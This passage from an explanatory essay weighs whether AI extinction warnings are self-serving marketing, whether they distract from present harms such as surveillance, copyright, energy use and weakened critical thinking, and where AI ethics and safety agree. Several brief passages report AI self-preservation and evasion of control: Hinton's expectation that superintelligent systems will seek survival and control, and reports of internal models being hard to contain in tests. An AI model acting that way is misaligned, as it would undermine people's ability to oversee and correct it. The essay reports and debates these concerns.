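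In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A critic can see this as two months of free publicity followed by a product launch. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company used those months to patch software and build the safeguards, which make the product worse for some paying customers. The tests don't show which view of Anthropic's motive is right, but they do show that the warning was substantially true, though it somewhat overstated the model's ability to find flaws. Anyone who dismissed the warning in April because Anthropic stood to gain would therefore have been mistaken about the model.

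This should make Anthropic a little more credible when it describes what its models can do now. It adds much less credibility to the company's predictions about superintelligence, because nobody can build a 32-step test for those. Bryan Cantrill, the co-founder of a computer company, wrote in a passage Willison quoted in September 2026 that people should be most careful "when raising the alarm". He complained that talk of AI helping people make biological weapons is too vague, and wanted to hear from a biologist.

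### Warnings from people with less to sell

The fear of superintelligence is much older than today's AI companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. So AI companies did not invent the danger to promote themselves, though they can still use it for that purpose.

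Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known scientist to warn from outside the AI companies. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, recounts that he left Google in 2023 and began campaigning to convince governments, companies and the public of the danger. He expects a superintelligent system to want to survive and gain more control, Fortune reported, and he thinks the companies' approach of keeping AI under human control will fail, a view that does little to promote them. Yudkowsky, whom The Guardian Weekly found the most pessimistic of the sceptics it interviewed, works for a non-profit research institute and wants the companies to stop.

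These people may still gain attention and, in some cases, book sales. A column in The Spectator Australia mocks Hinton and the former Google executive Mo Gawdat as "the ApocalyptAI", prophets who have filled a gap in the market left by climate campaigners. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, so he gave up less than a younger man would have. But anyone who writes for the public, including columnists who mock the prophets, can be suspected of seeking attention and sales.

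Daniel Kokotajlo is a better match for the person in the table who gives something up to speak. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares, which he has said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the threat and he kept the shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. His willingness to lose them is strong evidence that he meant what he said about the danger, but weaker evidence that he was right, because a sincere person can misjudge the risk.

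Staff who stay have raised similar worries. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop.

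Marketing could explain why executives say on stage that their models are almost too powerful to control, but it doesn't easily explain why their engineers say so at work. The report about a company's secret models is what the marketing claim predicts, and it did reach the public through the press. But the employees were arguing among themselves about whether to sell the models at all, and those who wanted training to stop were asking their employers to give up the next product. The employees also know the systems much better than any outside critic does.

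## Present harms and the argument that doom talk distracts from them

Even a sincere and correct warning about extinction can do damage if it draws attention away from harm that AI is already causing. Arwa Mahdawi's writing about AI is mostly about present harms, though some of her factual claims about them are better supported than others.

### The harms in her columns

Her 2019 column *The Domino's 'pizza checker' is just the beginning* is about surveillance at work. She treats the camera Domino's used to check pizzas as an early sign of monitoring that will spread to other people's jobs. A record of every badly made pizza can also show who was on shift.

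Her 2024 column on National Novel Writing Month is about writers' livelihoods. The charity had said that condemning AI outright had "classist and ableist undertones", partly because some writers can't afford to hire people to help them. Many published novelists objected that AI companies had trained models on their books without asking or paying. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement compensates authors for the piracy but doesn't protect writers from a model that competes with them.

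In 2026 Mahdawi wrote about the risk that what people confide to chatbots will be disclosed. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, describe a teenager who asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His question later appeared in court filings. Sam Altman has said that talking to ChatGPT doesn't carry the legal protection of talking to a doctor or lawyer.

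Mahdawi's June 2026 column on parenting is about a harm much older than AI, the unequal division of household work. According to the summary in the media profile *Arwa Mahdawi*, influencers promote chatbots as relief for mothers who do most of a household's planning, and Mahdawi treats the trend as a sign that this inequality persists. A mother who has ChatGPT plan the week's meals may save an hour, but she is still in charge of meals, and her husband has even less reason to learn to plan them.

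*Meet the AI vegans* (August 2025) covers several objections to AI, including its use of energy and water and its effect on critical thinking. Readers can check those two objections against measurements.

### A bottle of water and ten Google searches

Mahdawi illustrates AI's environmental impact with two comparisons, a bottle of water and ten times the energy of a Google search. Both resemble earlier estimates. In September 2024 the Washington Post and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water to write a 100-word email, slightly more than a half-litre bottle. The tenfold energy figure comes from dividing an estimate of 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request by the 0.3 watt-hours that Google gave for a search in 2009.

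Newer measurements for text are far lower. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), a paper by Google staff, reports that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water in May 2025. At that rate, a half-litre bottle of water is enough for about 1,900 prompts, and each prompt uses slightly less energy than a search did in 2009. Search has probably become more efficient since then, so a prompt may still use more energy than a search today.

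Google has an interest in reporting a low number, and a median doesn't show how much water the heaviest requests use. The company counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water used by the power stations that supply them. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the bottle would still cover about 190 prompts.

Mahdawi couldn't have used this paper, which came out two weeks after her column. Google also says that the energy per median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. That implies about 8 watt-hours in mid-2024, well over ten times the energy of a search, so her second comparison may have been fair for some chatbots then. By August 2025 the comparison was out of date for ordinary text, and Altman had already put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours that June.

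Images and video need separate figures. *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (2025) compared the energy use of 17 image models because, according to its introduction, earlier research had neglected it. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found a 20-fold difference between image models, which depended on the resolution and the number of processing steps as well as the model's size, so a single figure for "an AI image" means little. For one model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, MIT Technology Review estimated in 2025 that a standard image took about 0.6 watt-hours.

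| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | Multiple of a 2009 Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| One image, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.6 | 2 |
| One short video, lowest to highest model | 7 to 322 | 24 to 1,070 |

*Where Do the Joules Go?* provides the video figures. The measurements don't all cover the same equipment, so the comparison is rough, but "ten times a Google search" is clearly too high for typical text and far too low for video. These per-prompt figures don't show whether data centres do harm. People who live near a data centre share its water and power supply, so they care about its total use, which can rise even as each prompt uses less.

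### Does AI weaken critical thinking?

Mahdawi's remark about critical thinking most likely refers to an MIT Media Lab study that made headlines in June 2025. Chow (2025) reports in *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* that the researchers divided 54 people aged 18 to 39 from the Boston area into three groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with Google's search engine and the third with no help, while sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the lowest brain engagement. A Microsoft survey of office workers from the same year is another possible source, but it relied on people's own accounts of how hard they had been thinking.

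Some of the MIT participants later switched methods, and those who had been using ChatGPT remained less engaged when they wrote unaided. The researchers called this "cognitive debt". Peter Attia, a physician who writes about health, objected that they had designed the study to measure engagement with a task, not damage to thinking. People who use a calculator also do less mental work, but that alone doesn't show they have got worse at arithmetic. The groups were also small, and only 18 people took part in the final session.

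A 2026 study from the same laboratory comes closer to testing Mahdawi's claim, because it measured how well people did after losing the AI. Mansoor reports in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* that researchers followed 67 people for four weeks and quizzed them on whether pairs of news headlines and images were real. The chatbots helped while people had them, but participants who had relied on AI to check facts got worse at spotting misinformation on their own, according to MIT News. This is decent evidence about one skill, practised in one way for a month. Mahdawi's general worry looks more reasonable now than when she wrote the column, when it had little support beyond the essay study.

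### What the distraction claim needs

The distraction argument is that people have limited attention for AI's dangers, existential risk takes some of it, and present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would. The conclusion doesn't follow if talk of extinction makes people pay more attention to AI in general. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI's dangers one year, 80 of them on present harms, and 200 the next year, 100 on present harms and 100 on extinction. A critic who looked only at the share of stories on present harms would see it fall from 80% to 50% and call this distraction, even though the number of those stories rose from 80 to 100.

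Mahdawi writes about AI's present harms, but she doesn't seem to argue that talk of doom distracts from them. She has made this kind of argument about another subject. According to the profile's summary of an August 2026 column, she called the row over "Woke 1.0", the progressive politics of roughly 2018 to 2021, a distracting sideshow from crises such as immigration detention and abortion restrictions. She could easily have written the same about extinction and AI, so it is slightly telling that she apparently hasn't, though she writes about AI too rarely for anyone to read much into it.

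Other writers argue more fully that talk of doom distracts from present harms. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, applies this argument mainly to talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. It argues that the promise of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. It also says that warnings of extinction reduce the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. AI Now further argues that putting AGI ahead of other solutions makes technical experts the main authorities on questions that other people understand better, such as how nurses should use AI or whether a school should use face recognition on its pupils.

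One of AI Now's own examples suggests that fear may not be the main problem. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, played down the climate impact of data centres by saying that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway. As AI Now describes the reasoning, we should therefore build more data centres, because AGI has the best chance of solving it. People can use this argument to dismiss a present harm without mentioning extinction. If hope can also distract from present harms, silencing the people who warn of doom would leave much of the problem in place.

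Heer is more concerned with war. He writes that speculation about AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about AI that is "fully obedient to its human masters". His example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on in 2024. According to Abraham, the Israeli military used Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza and another system to track them to their homes, where the military bombed them with their families. The military has disputed this, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

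If Abraham is right, this harm is far graver than any in Mahdawi's AI columns, and it didn't require a machine to disobey people. But Heer doesn't show that talk of extinction is why people ignore it. Many people who ignore Gaza have political reasons unrelated to AI. Some people who fear superintelligence, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have also campaigned against autonomous weapons.

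In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, answered that, whatever they believed, such talk was a convenient way to avoid known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But that opposition grew during more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction, so the warnings can't have distracted the public very effectively. Lennard may still be right that the talk is convenient, since executives can try to change the subject and fail.

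### What survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited all the participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

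They assigned three groups of participants to read five headlines with opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news in the style of the New York Times. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. If doom talk distracts people from immediate harms, these effects should be negative.

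| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

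A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if no real effect exists, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing 69 effects that don't exist would produce three or four "significant" results by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Six of the seven estimates go against the distraction claim, though only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh just misses significance, but it is hard to dismiss because it shows what a critic would expect, a fall of 0.42 points in how much people think immediate harms matter. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce that result, and its published figures are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

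The online post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because a participant can rate every danger at 9 out of 10, while newspapers have limited front-page space and foundations have limited budgets. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of them. And comparing those readers with people who read nothing doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction *replaces* one about biased hiring software. Hoes herself was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

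In the closest later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action. They didn't measure whether one worry displaces another, but their results suggest that extinction competes poorly for the public's attention, and give people who fear it a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

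### Lawmakers have less time than the public

The distraction claim is more plausible for governments. O'Shaughnessy accepted in 2023 that policymakers could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but pointed out that limited time and political capital often force them to choose. He cited the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year, which applied only to future models more powerful than any then available. He also cited Altman's Senate testimony, in which Altman proposed licences that were "not for what these models are capable of today" and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also warned that treating superintelligence as a national security issue moves decisions into forums that leave out civil rights groups.

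In these cases, companies faced few consequences for present harms while officials discussed future ones, but that doesn't show that officials would otherwise have been tough. Altman could have avoided the copyright questions by talking about cures for cancer instead.

O'Sullivan argues that political energy in several countries now goes to speculative systems, and cites Britain's AI Security Institute, whose mandate centres on extreme risks. The European Union's AI Act fits his argument less well, as he partly concedes. It bans most uses of AI to read employees' emotions at work, which is close to the surveillance Mahdawi worried about in 2019. It also sets duties for the makers of the most powerful general models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, as part of a drive to simplify business regulation. At least in that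 case, the pressure to delay rules against present harms came from worries about cost rather than about extinction.

A proper test would compare hearings, grants and staff time before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and estimate what would have happened without it. That estimate is hard to make because ChatGPT had appeared only six months earlier and increased attention to every kind of AI risk.

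### Between AI ethics and AI safety

Mahdawi's subjects mostly belong to AI ethics. She writes about bosses watching workers, companies using writers' work and women doing more than their share at home. She also complains that companies rush out AI products without proper testing, a complaint AI safety researchers make constantly.

People in both camps want outsiders to test AI systems and companies to answer for the results. *Can Humanity Survive AI* draws on interviews with Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, two researchers known for exposing discriminatory AI. In a 2018 study, Buolamwini and a colleague tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In the British government's hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders also measured what a company's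 product did, though the danger was very different.

The camps also share a complaint about consent. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) objects that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's agreement. People can accept that objection whether they worry about extinction or biased hiring programs. Even Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, wants the companies to stop pursuing it and concentrate on useful products, because he blames the pursuit for harms that AI does now.

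AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree more when a remedy for one danger makes another worse. Many ethics researchers want companies to publish their models and training data so that anyone can look for bias. Many safety researchers fear that a company can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it. Limited budgets also cause conflict, since a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose how many to assign to hiring software and how many to rogue AI.

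How to divide the inspectors depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to assign some inspectors to the problem, but it doesn't determine how many. AI ethics researchers can fairly reply that flawed systems are certainly harming people now.

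Pope Leo XIV appeals to both sides. According to The Week's *AI*, his May 2026 encyclical says that AI is fuelling unemployment, damaging the environment and reducing workers to "cogs in a machine". It also warns against trusting AI with lethal decisions and says that ready-made answers can weaken people's judgment. The encyclical includes nearly all of Mahdawi's complaints. In *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, Schneider (2026) reads it as an answer to the "secular apocalypses" of AI culture, which would place Leo closer to AI ethicists than to the signatories of the extinction statement.

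Mahdawi rarely praises powerful men in her columns, but she praises the pope in *Thank God for Pope Leo* (June 2026). She agrees with his politics, so her praise isn't only for his views on AI. Unlike the executives she mocks, he has no AI product to sell. That makes him a more disinterested witness than Altman, but it doesn't make him better informed about the labour market. His claim that AI is fuelling unemployment needs the same kind of evidence as a company's claim that AI will create jobs.
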